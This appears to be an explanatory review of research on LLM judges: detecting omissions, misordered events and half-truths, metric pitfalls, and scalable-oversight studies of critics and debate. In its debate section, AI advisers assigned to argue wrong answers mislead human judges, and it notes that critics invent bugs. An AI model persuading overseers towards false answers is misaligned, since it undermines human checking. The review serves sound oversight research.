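Models struggle to notice missing text even when they are given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks, all of which a simple program could solve, used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code.

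Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1, 0.71, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.70, in runs where both models reasoned at length first. Gemini scored 0.95 on numbers and 0.87 on poems but only 0.31 on code, where no model scored above 0.40. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models were trying to reconstruct the original.

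Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models found them with an F1 of about 0.995. When lines were missing, the same models scored 0.74, 0.33 and 0.30. The *Harry Potter* lines were out of place in a poem, which may have made them easier to spot than an ordinary addition.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because they work by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.40 to 0.62. These gains fit their explanation, but the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

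These results are for older models. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked the 2025 models highest in June 2026. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a May 2026 pipeline built on the even older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pipeline scored 0.99 on poems and 1.00 on numbers, but 0.45 on code. Its label includes the word "code", so the model may have written a program to make the comparison. Neither leaderboard shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 do unaided.

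### Missing facts in medical notes

Most real omissions are harder to find than a deleted line, because the source and the text use different words. Clinics now use AI "scribes" to draft medical notes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of the errors in such notes.

To test whether AI judges can find facts missing from a consultation note, researchers listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and repaired a note until it contained them. They then made flawed copies with one change each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They measured how reliably each of eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the repaired note. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, the designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only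 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice a judge sees one note, not a pair, and no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but did not make them useful for finding omissions. This weakness may be specific to models, because physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

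The judges did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. As in Zhang's third design, this replaces a question about what is missing with a series of questions about whether something is there. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that did everything in one call caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

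These rates give a d' of 1.20 for the single call and 1.24 for the separate checks, so the two methods distinguish complete notes from incomplete ones about equally well. The single call finds more omissions because it flags notes more readily. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 112 complete notes. The separate checks have the advantage that each flag identifies the missing fact and how serious its loss is.

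Both versions still missed most omissions, and they failed when a fact removed from one part of the note still appeared in another. About a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. In one case, the researchers deleted an important finding from the record of the examination, but the doctor's conclusions still mentioned it. A judge that checks only whether the finding is in the note will mark it as present, even though the examination record now reads as if nobody had found anything.

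The reference can also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind in the one collection they break down by type. A judge that gets its list of facts by splitting such a note cannot notice anything the clinician left out.

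### True events in a false order

A list of facts from the source does not help with the story about Amy, because the summary contains all of them. Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a benchmark of such stories, from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a set amount. The model then wrote a new text in which the events happened in the shuffled order. People checked 200 of these texts and found that nearly all changed the meaning but kept the events intact.

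The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that a method scores the true summary above the misleading one. Random guessing gives 50%. Texts with the least shuffling are the hardest to tell from true ones.

| Method | Most shuffled | Least shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (checks single facts) | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore (checks single sentences) | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
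| GPT-4o-mini on the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore (checks facts and their order) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini here, so the same model did 14 points better when it read the whole text than when it checked single facts. But even with the whole text, it often failed to flag even the most heavily shuffled stories.

DoveScore is the researchers' own attempt to keep the splitting and restore the order. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

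order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of the text's facts that are events. The simplified story about Amy has three events and no descriptions, so α is 1. All three events are supported, but the outing wrongly comes before both the violence and the breakup, so two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order and the order score is 0.33. The story gets a DoveScore of 0.33, while its FActScore is 100%.

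On the benchmark, however, DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point on average, and did slightly worse on the least shuffled stories. DoveScore's weak point may be the step where the model works out the order of events in a long source. All these figures come from a small 2024 model or models of similar age, and a current judge might do much better with the whole text.

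### One biography, two people

Claim-by-claim checking can also miss errors that come from combining true facts about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies from Wikipedia passages about people who share a name. One of Meta's Llama 2 models wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Dick Hanley the swimmer was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was a different man, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports each statement, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though no such man existed.

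Their corrected version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. The score for a biography that mixed three men called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. For two of the open models, human annotators gave D-FActScores 8 to 16% below the ordinary scores. Those models date from 2023, when ChatGPT already mixed people up much less.

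DoveScore restores the order of events and D-FActScore restores the identity of a person, both of which are lost when a text is split into claims. A pipeline that uses either method can still miss other misleading combinations, such as a false causal link between two events given in the right order.

### Half-truths

Some claims mislead because of what they leave out, even though there is no reference answer for what they should include. Suppose a politician boasts of cutting the national debt by 15%, but the debt had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have grown to 120 and then fallen to 102, so the boast is true even though the debt is higher than when the term began. The percentages come from *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

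An earlier study, *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025), defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits information that would make its implied message much less plausible. The judge therefore has to work out the claim's implied message as well as its literal meaning. The researchers built a benchmark of about 15,000 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a method called TRACER that reviews another system's verdict.

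TRACER first separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it omits. It then infers the claim's intended message and lists the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, it checks whether the message would still hold if the assumption were false. If not, it looks for omitted evidence that bears on the assumption and uses it to reconsider the verdict.

One claim was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". A checker that splits claims into parts rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER then inferred that the claim blamed Obama's policies, found that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

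The table shows how two systems handled the half-true claims, with and without TRACER.

| System | Half-truths recognised | "Half-true" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the claim | 37.9% | 53.7% |
| Splits the claim, plus TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Reasons about the whole claim | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Reasons about the whole claim, plus TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% |

The system that split the claim recognised far fewer half-truths, but splitting may not be the reason. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other system ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered "half-true" more readily, as its lower precision shows. The effect of TRACER is clearer. With it, both systems recognised more half-truths, and a slightly larger share of their half-true verdicts were right.

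Looking for omissions can also produce false alarms, because almost every claim leaves something out. When TRACER listed assumptions without testing whether the message depended on them, F1 on half-truths rose from 0.51 to 0.61. But the average F1 over true, half-true and false claims fell from 0.65 to 0.62, because the system called too many other claims half-true. Including the test raised the average to 0.66 and kept F1 on half-truths at about 0.61.

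The judge also needs evidence that contains the missing context. In the 2026 study, a single GPT-4o-mini judge had an F1 of 0.51 on half-truths when it received all the relevant evidence, and 0.42 when it received the top 20 passages from a search. A search based on the politician's claim will tend to return passages about the 15% cut, so the judge may never receive evidence of the 20% rise.

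## How can one tell whether a framing made the judge better or only stricter?

Researchers often compare framings with one overall score, such as accuracy or F1. That score can rise just because the judge flags claims more readily, even if it is no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

The invented framings A and B from earlier both have a d' of 2.49, but A flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, while B flags 95% and 20%. The table gives their scores on three test sets that differ only in the share of claims that are wrong. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

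| Share of claims that are wrong | Accuracy (A, B) | F1 (A, B) | Kappa (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94%, 81% | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| 50% | 88%, 88% | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 90% | 82%, 94% | 0.89, 0.96 | 0.42, 0.68 |

A scores higher on every metric in the first row and B does in the last, although the judge behaves the same way throughout. On the balanced set, A and B have the same accuracy and kappa only because they are equally biased in opposite directions, and F1 is still slightly higher for the stricter framing.

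Raw agreement with people overstates a judge's quality even more, since some of it comes from chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, a judge that agreed with people on 85% of pairs in MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Part of that gap is probably because the 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties.

### Medical notes in matched pairs

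If a test pairs every faulty text with a correct version, a judge cannot pass it just by flagging more texts. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used 680 such pairs of medical notes from four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence. In one pair, the faulty note named the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection.

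Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them trained for medicine, judged each note without seeing the other note in its pair. Each model ran with two prompts and two sampling settings. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Random verdicts would get 25% of pairs right on a balanced set, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, got 28.0% right.

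F1 made the models look much better than balanced accuracy or pair scores did. In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was 60% or lower. A judge that flags every note in a balanced set has an F1 of 0.67 and gets no pairs right. On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

A model can have a pair score below 25% without being worse than a coin at telling the notes apart, because the score also falls when the model gives both notes the same verdict, which is likely when they are nearly identical. Flagging both notes adds equally to H and F, and clearing both adds to neither. So the share of pairs with both verdicts right, minus the share with both wrong, equals H − F. The last column below uses this relation and the published averages to estimate how often both verdicts were wrong.

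| Judge | H | F | Both right | Both wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 83.5% | 72.2% | 17.0% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 89.1% | 7.1% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% | 3% |

When Llama 3.1 70B gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times in five, so it had some ability to tell them apart, while Mistral 7B had none. Both models' pair scores were below 25%, so the pair score alone doesn't show this difference, and the share of pairs with both verdicts wrong should be reported beside it.

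The judges also had to quote the text they considered wrong. When a model flagged both notes in a pair from the larger English set, it quoted the faulty sentence from the faulty note about 70% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for picking a sentence at random. In 38% of these pairs, the model also quoted the matching sentence from the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant passage but often misjudge it. They acknowledge that the passage may stand out anyway, as a sentence naming a diagnosis or a drug would in any note.

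Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the models flagged notes. The second prompt included instructions to be conservative and to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models went from flagging at least 60% of notes to fewer than 40%. Yet at least 13 models scored below 25% on pairs under either prompt.

The tendency to flag notes also varied with language. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, though part of that difference may be justified, since 64% of the Japanese notes contained errors, compared with half of the Chinese ones. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judges that give ratings. Their scores shifted substantially with the language of the text, while their accuracy at choosing the better of two answers stayed fairly stable.

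Zhang and Beheshti ran one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, on the larger English set. It got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. But its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.68 that a judge would get by flagging every note in that set, so someone choosing by F1 would have rejected the judge that got the most pairs right.

The open models are weak by current standards, and none received worked examples. All the errors replaced one statement with another, so the results don't cover omissions or added claims.

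### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether answer-first checking works better than direct comparison on claims about clinical trials. It starts with several hundred correct claims and makes a corrupted version of each by changing one detail, such as the number of patients. The same judge model then checks every version under both framings, with each version in a separate call. Because both framings are tested on the same claims, differences in claim difficulty can't explain a difference in their results.

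People should confirm that each change makes the claim wrong. Models could do this more cheaply, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that using models to validate pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences favours pairs that are already easy for models. The team should also include some natural errors, since planted ones may be easier to catch.

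The team should test each framing with several wordings. In the clinical study, Llama 3.1 70B's pair score on one English set ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four combinations of prompt and sampling setting. With only one wording per framing, the team could mistake such variation for an effect of the framing. It should choose the wordings using a separate set of claims, because prompts tuned on the test items will look better than they are.

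The prompts also have to be equally detailed. Both should define an error the same way, give the same rule on rounding, offer the same verdicts and contain the same number of worked examples. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding nine worked examples made nearly every model it tested a better fact checker, with OpenAI's o1 rising from a macro F1 of 85.4 to 88.7. If only the answer-first prompt had examples, the team comparing the prompts would attribute that gain to the order of the steps.

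Answer-first checking takes an extra call, so the team should report how many calls and tokens each framing uses and how much it costs. The team should also test direct comparison with the same budget, for example by letting the judge reason longer or by taking a vote over repeated calls.

Misses and false alarms need separate figures for each condition. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. The models answered under six different prompts. Over 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The samples were too small to rule out chance, and the reference labels came from another model. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-alarm rates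 of around 20 to 30% would take about 292 correct items per condition.

A flag on a corrupted claim should count as a catch only if the judge identifies the changed detail. Otherwise a judge that flags every claim gets credit for errors it never identified. ErrorBench found that a hint about the number of errors greatly improved scores for counting them but barely improved scores for locating them.

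The last step is a paired statistical test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for yes-or-no verdicts. The test uses only the items on which the two conditions gave different results. Suppose direct comparison wrongly flags 30 of 200 correct claims and answer-first checking wrongly flags 18. If 14 of those false alarms appeared only under direct comparison and 2 only under answer-first checking, the p-value is about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 27 appeared only under direct comparison and 15 only under answer-first checking, the totals would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.07.

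The team runs this test once on the correct claims and once on the corrupted ones. Using several wordings produces many verdicts per claim, and the analysis should treat those verdicts as one group instead of as independent evidence.

If a framing reduces one kind of error without increasing the other, it is better for claims like these. If misses fall while false alarms rise, d' and c give a first indication of whether discrimination changed. If the judge also returns a confidence score, the team can check more directly by setting the cut-offs so that both framings have the same false-alarm rate, then comparing their miss rates.

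### When the labels are wrong or open to dispute

All of these measures depend on labels that mark which claims are correct. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, after removing unverifiable claims and claims copied from their sources. Four models checked every item, and other model judges screened their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the benchmark's label. This left 344 items for people to review. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items, together about 16% of the whole set. The other 68 were the models' mistakes.

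The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, the small specialised checker, fell from second to fifth among nine models, while o1 and two other reasoning models each moved up one place.

Seo and colleagues point out that the 16% does not describe the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items. Their method may also favour general-purpose models. Reviewers saw only items where at least one of four such models disagreed with the label, so they could not find wrong labels that all four models agreed with. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but the remaining models may make similar judgements.

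The published totals imply that most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The original labels had therefore been too strict more often than too lenient, which would have unfairly favored any framing that made a judge stricter.

Ambiguous items can create the same advantage even when nobody has made a mistake. In one item, the claim and the document used the names "Red Devils" and "United", and a reader has to know that both can mean Manchester United. Another kind involves rounding, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. A strict reader of "supported" requires the document to state the claim outright, while a lenient reader accepts common knowledge and reasonable rounding.

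Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test claims are clear, and the verdict on the other 100 depends on how they are read. A judge gets 90% of the clear claims right under both a strict and a lenient framing. The strict framing leads it to flag 80 of those 100 claims, and the lenient one leads it to flag 20.

| How the labels treat disputed claims | Accuracy, strict framing | Accuracy, lenient framing |
|---|---|---|
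| All unsupported | 89% | 83% |
| All supported | 83% | 89% |
| Left out | 90% | 90% |

The six-point gap comes entirely from the labelling rule. This happened in practice in Zhang's test of splitting the answer or the reference, where the ranking of the designs reversed when one person relabelled nine answers.

To avoid this, the team can write down its standard for "supported" before the test and include it in every prompt. Two people should label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team should report results separately for claims the two still disagree on after discussion, because a framing that does better only on those claims has changed the judge's standard rather than improved its judgement.

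### Correcting a reported error rate

Once a team has chosen a framing, it may use the judge to estimate how often a model makes errors. The judge's flags include wrong claims that it caught and correct claims that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = H × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction introduced earlier, (flag rate − F) / (H − F), which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

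Suppose a judge flags 18% of 10,000 claims. In a separate sample labeled by people, it flags 80 of 100 wrong claims and 10 of 100 correct ones. The estimated share of claims that are actually wrong is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 11.4%, so the raw figure of 18% is more than one and a half times the estimate.

The small sample makes that estimate uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

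[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + t² × H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

where p is the flag rate, n the number of claims the judge checked, t the estimated true rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of correct and wrong claims that people labelled. In the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 19%. About 95% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that when violations are rare, most of the human labels should go to items without one.

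People could instead label 200 claims drawn at random from the 10,000 and ignore the judge. If they found the same error rate, the interval would run from about 7% to 16%, which is narrower. The correction is more useful when the judge is very accurate or when one labelled sample can serve many later batches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and the correction did not beat estimating the rate directly from the same number of labels for any of them. It did beat direct estimation with GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark.

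Taking H and F from a different framing can badly distort the result. When 5% of the claims are wrong, framing B flags 23.75% of all claims. Correcting that figure with framing A's rates gives an estimate that (0.2375 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 25%, of the claims are wrong.

A similar problem can arise when the judge and the prompt stay the same but a different model writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. H − F was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The formula divides by H − F, so when that difference is small, small errors in the rates cause large errors in the result. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models made the more accurate one look clearly worse.

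A low flag rate is not reassuring on its own either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that a judge that misses most failures can report almost none even when there are many.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Many researchers check a judge against a small human-labelled sample, report high agreement, and then treat all its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows how this can produce a false finding, using 860 essays that US students learning English wrote on four topics. A panel of six models scored the essays from 1 to 5. On 30 essays per topic, the panel's kappa with trained raters was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement".

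The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel rated essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high and those on another about 0.06 points too low. Errors that small hardly affect overall agreement, but they all shift the comparison between topics in the same direction.

In Arawjo's simulations of scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that when a judge makes less random error, a small, consistent bias is easier to detect and so to mistake for a real difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa did reduce the risk. But in one setting with a strong bias, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

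Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method takes the judge's average score on all items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones. It also accounts for the uncertainty from having only a small labelled sample. With the correction, the p-value for the essays was 0.31. When the essays for people to label were chosen at random 300 times, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time.

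The method requires human labels on randomly chosen items that were not used to adjust the judge's prompt. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition. In the essay study, 30 human labels per topic combined with the judge's scores were about as informative as 47 human labels alone.

Crayton found a similar distortion with factual claims. According to the automatic scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often when a user's follow-up expressed confidence in them than when it neutrally asked them to reconsider. Two other models labelled the same 300 pairs of answers, and the difference was 2.3 points using either model's labels, which could be due to chance.

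## What have experiments with AI critics and debate shown about these errors?

The judge worked alone in most of the experiments so far. Another model often helps the judge in research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI output that people cannot fully check themselves.

In the earlier example, a report wrongly claims that a clinical trial enrolled 412 patients. A critic lists faults in the report and might point out that 412 is the number screened. In what researchers call consultancy, an adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can often ask it questions. In a debate, one model argues for 412 and another for 388, and the judge decides which is right.

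Adding a critic or a debate changes the judge's task, but it also gives the judge new information. For example, a critic may point out a difference between screening and enrolment that the judge would have missed. If the judge then makes fewer errors, the cause may be that information rather than the new framing.

### Critics that catch more also invent more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family that reads a program and comments on quoted passages. To get known errors for training and testing, contractors put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

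The critic's task was open listing. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the bug, and the more likely it was to include invented bugs or trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

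The predicted rating came from a model trained on contractors' rankings. Raising the bonus favoured longer critiques, which missed fewer errors but invented more. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance would be best for training other models. Finding out would have required a separate round of human feedback and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

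OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the value of a comment roughly as follows:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × A

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S the benefit of catching a real bug, V the effort of checking the comment, and A the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when p exceeds (V + A) / (S + A). Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of damage. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above about 21%. If catching the bug would save 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%.

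For the deployed reviewer, the team accepted slightly more misses to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. For the automatic checks that score a model while it learns to write code, they prioritize catching mistakes and tolerate more false alarms. This partly answers the question CriticGPT left open, but it is a design judgement, and they report no experiment that trained models under different balances of misses and false alarms.

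Instructions changed how readily the reviewer reported faults, from only the most certain and critical ones to as many findings as possible. This moved it along the trade-off between catching faults and avoiding false alarms. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and letting it run code made it better at telling real faults from false ones, so it caught more critical issues and also raised fewer false alarms.

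### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a faulty solution without finding the fault. If it relies on superficial signs of error, it could score well on easy problems and fail on harder ones, where those signs are missing.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in which experts marked or described the errors. The solutions cover medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, judged whether each solution was correct and identified any error. Another Claude model decided whether the error they named matched the one the expert had found.

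The table shows the best model's result for each measure. F1 treats "correct" as the positive verdict, so it measures how well judges recognise correct work.

| Material | Verdict F1, best model | Verdict F1, people | Right error named, best model | Right error named, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
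| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | – | 40% | 26% |

The human score for medical exam questions comes from one clinician, so it is a weak standard. The surgery score comes from a majority vote of three clinicians, who did about as well as the best model.

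On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the error, which a comparison of verdicts alone would not have shown.

The last row was the hardest test. Each argument correctly concluded whether a program worked, but its reasoning was wrong. Judges and experts often missed the faulty reasoning, perhaps because the correct conclusion gave them no reason to be suspicious. The low human score also suggests that experts would describe some of these faults differently. The same problem arises whenever one model checks another's critique and that critique reaches the right verdict through a bad argument.

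### People who expect the model to be right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested 106 freelancers on 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew, as people who check AI output usually do, that the model was right most of the time. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received six lines of research that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer.

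Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer without research would have done just as well.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The AI judges that checked feedback on students' programs may have made the same kind of mistake, accepting work because they found nothing against it. Experts also thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

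The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes in full an earlier experiment in which 192 participants each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read a model-written argument for each possible answer.

Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. But when the model's initial answer was wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. With the average shift, someone who began 50% confident in that answer would end up about 74% confident with the arguments and 83% without them.

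Reading both sides therefore made people less ready to accept the model's answer, which reduces misses. It did not clearly improve their judgement overall, and their stated probabilities were less accurate than the other group's. The advantage on wrong answers came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On general knowledge questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model otherwise, though harder questions could also explain the longer conversations. If that strategy explains why they did better, it will help less as models come to know everything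 their checkers know.

### One adviser against two debaters

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with AI debate as ways to help people judge 121 claims about COVID-19. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged some claims after three rounds with one GPT-4o adviser and others after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o. The models had relevant sources to cite. The table shows how often people were right before and after the advice or debate.

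| Prior views | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its advantage over the adviser was large for people with mainstream views, because the adviser made them worse at judging claims. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and the adviser could be due to chance.

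The adviser was assigned a side at random and argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. People's accuracy, calculated from the published counts, rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be as accurate with one that was right about 70% of the time as they were with debate. GPT-4 in the confirmation bias study was more reliable than that. The comparison therefore shows that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but it does not show that debate works better than advice from a typical model.

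An adviser that chooses its own side might be more dangerous when it errs, since its mistakes will tend to fall on hard questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined this with AI judges by selecting the sessions in which an adviser, or one of two debaters, argued for the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Those answers were right 71 to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task.

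Judges accepted the model's chosen answer less often after a debate than after hearing only an adviser. They caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Debate may have helped judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but greater scepticism alone would produce the same pattern. On questions about an article, judges were more accurate overall after hearing only the adviser, because the adviser was usually right.

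### Debate as a way to pass on information

The study by Kenton and colleagues also shows how much of debate's benefit comes from information the judge lacks. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and it and three weaker models served as judges.

In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On these tasks, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than when answering without help. Judges, even weak ones, did better still when they could read the article themselves instead of relying on the debaters' quotations from it.

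On mathematics, logic and general knowledge tasks, where nobody had an article to consult, judges did little or no better with debate than when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering the question directly. On every type of task, judges did better with debate than with an adviser assigned a side at random, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison.

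These models are now old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a newer test in which the judge could see all the evidence and no model had to argue against its own assessment of the answer. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the defence.

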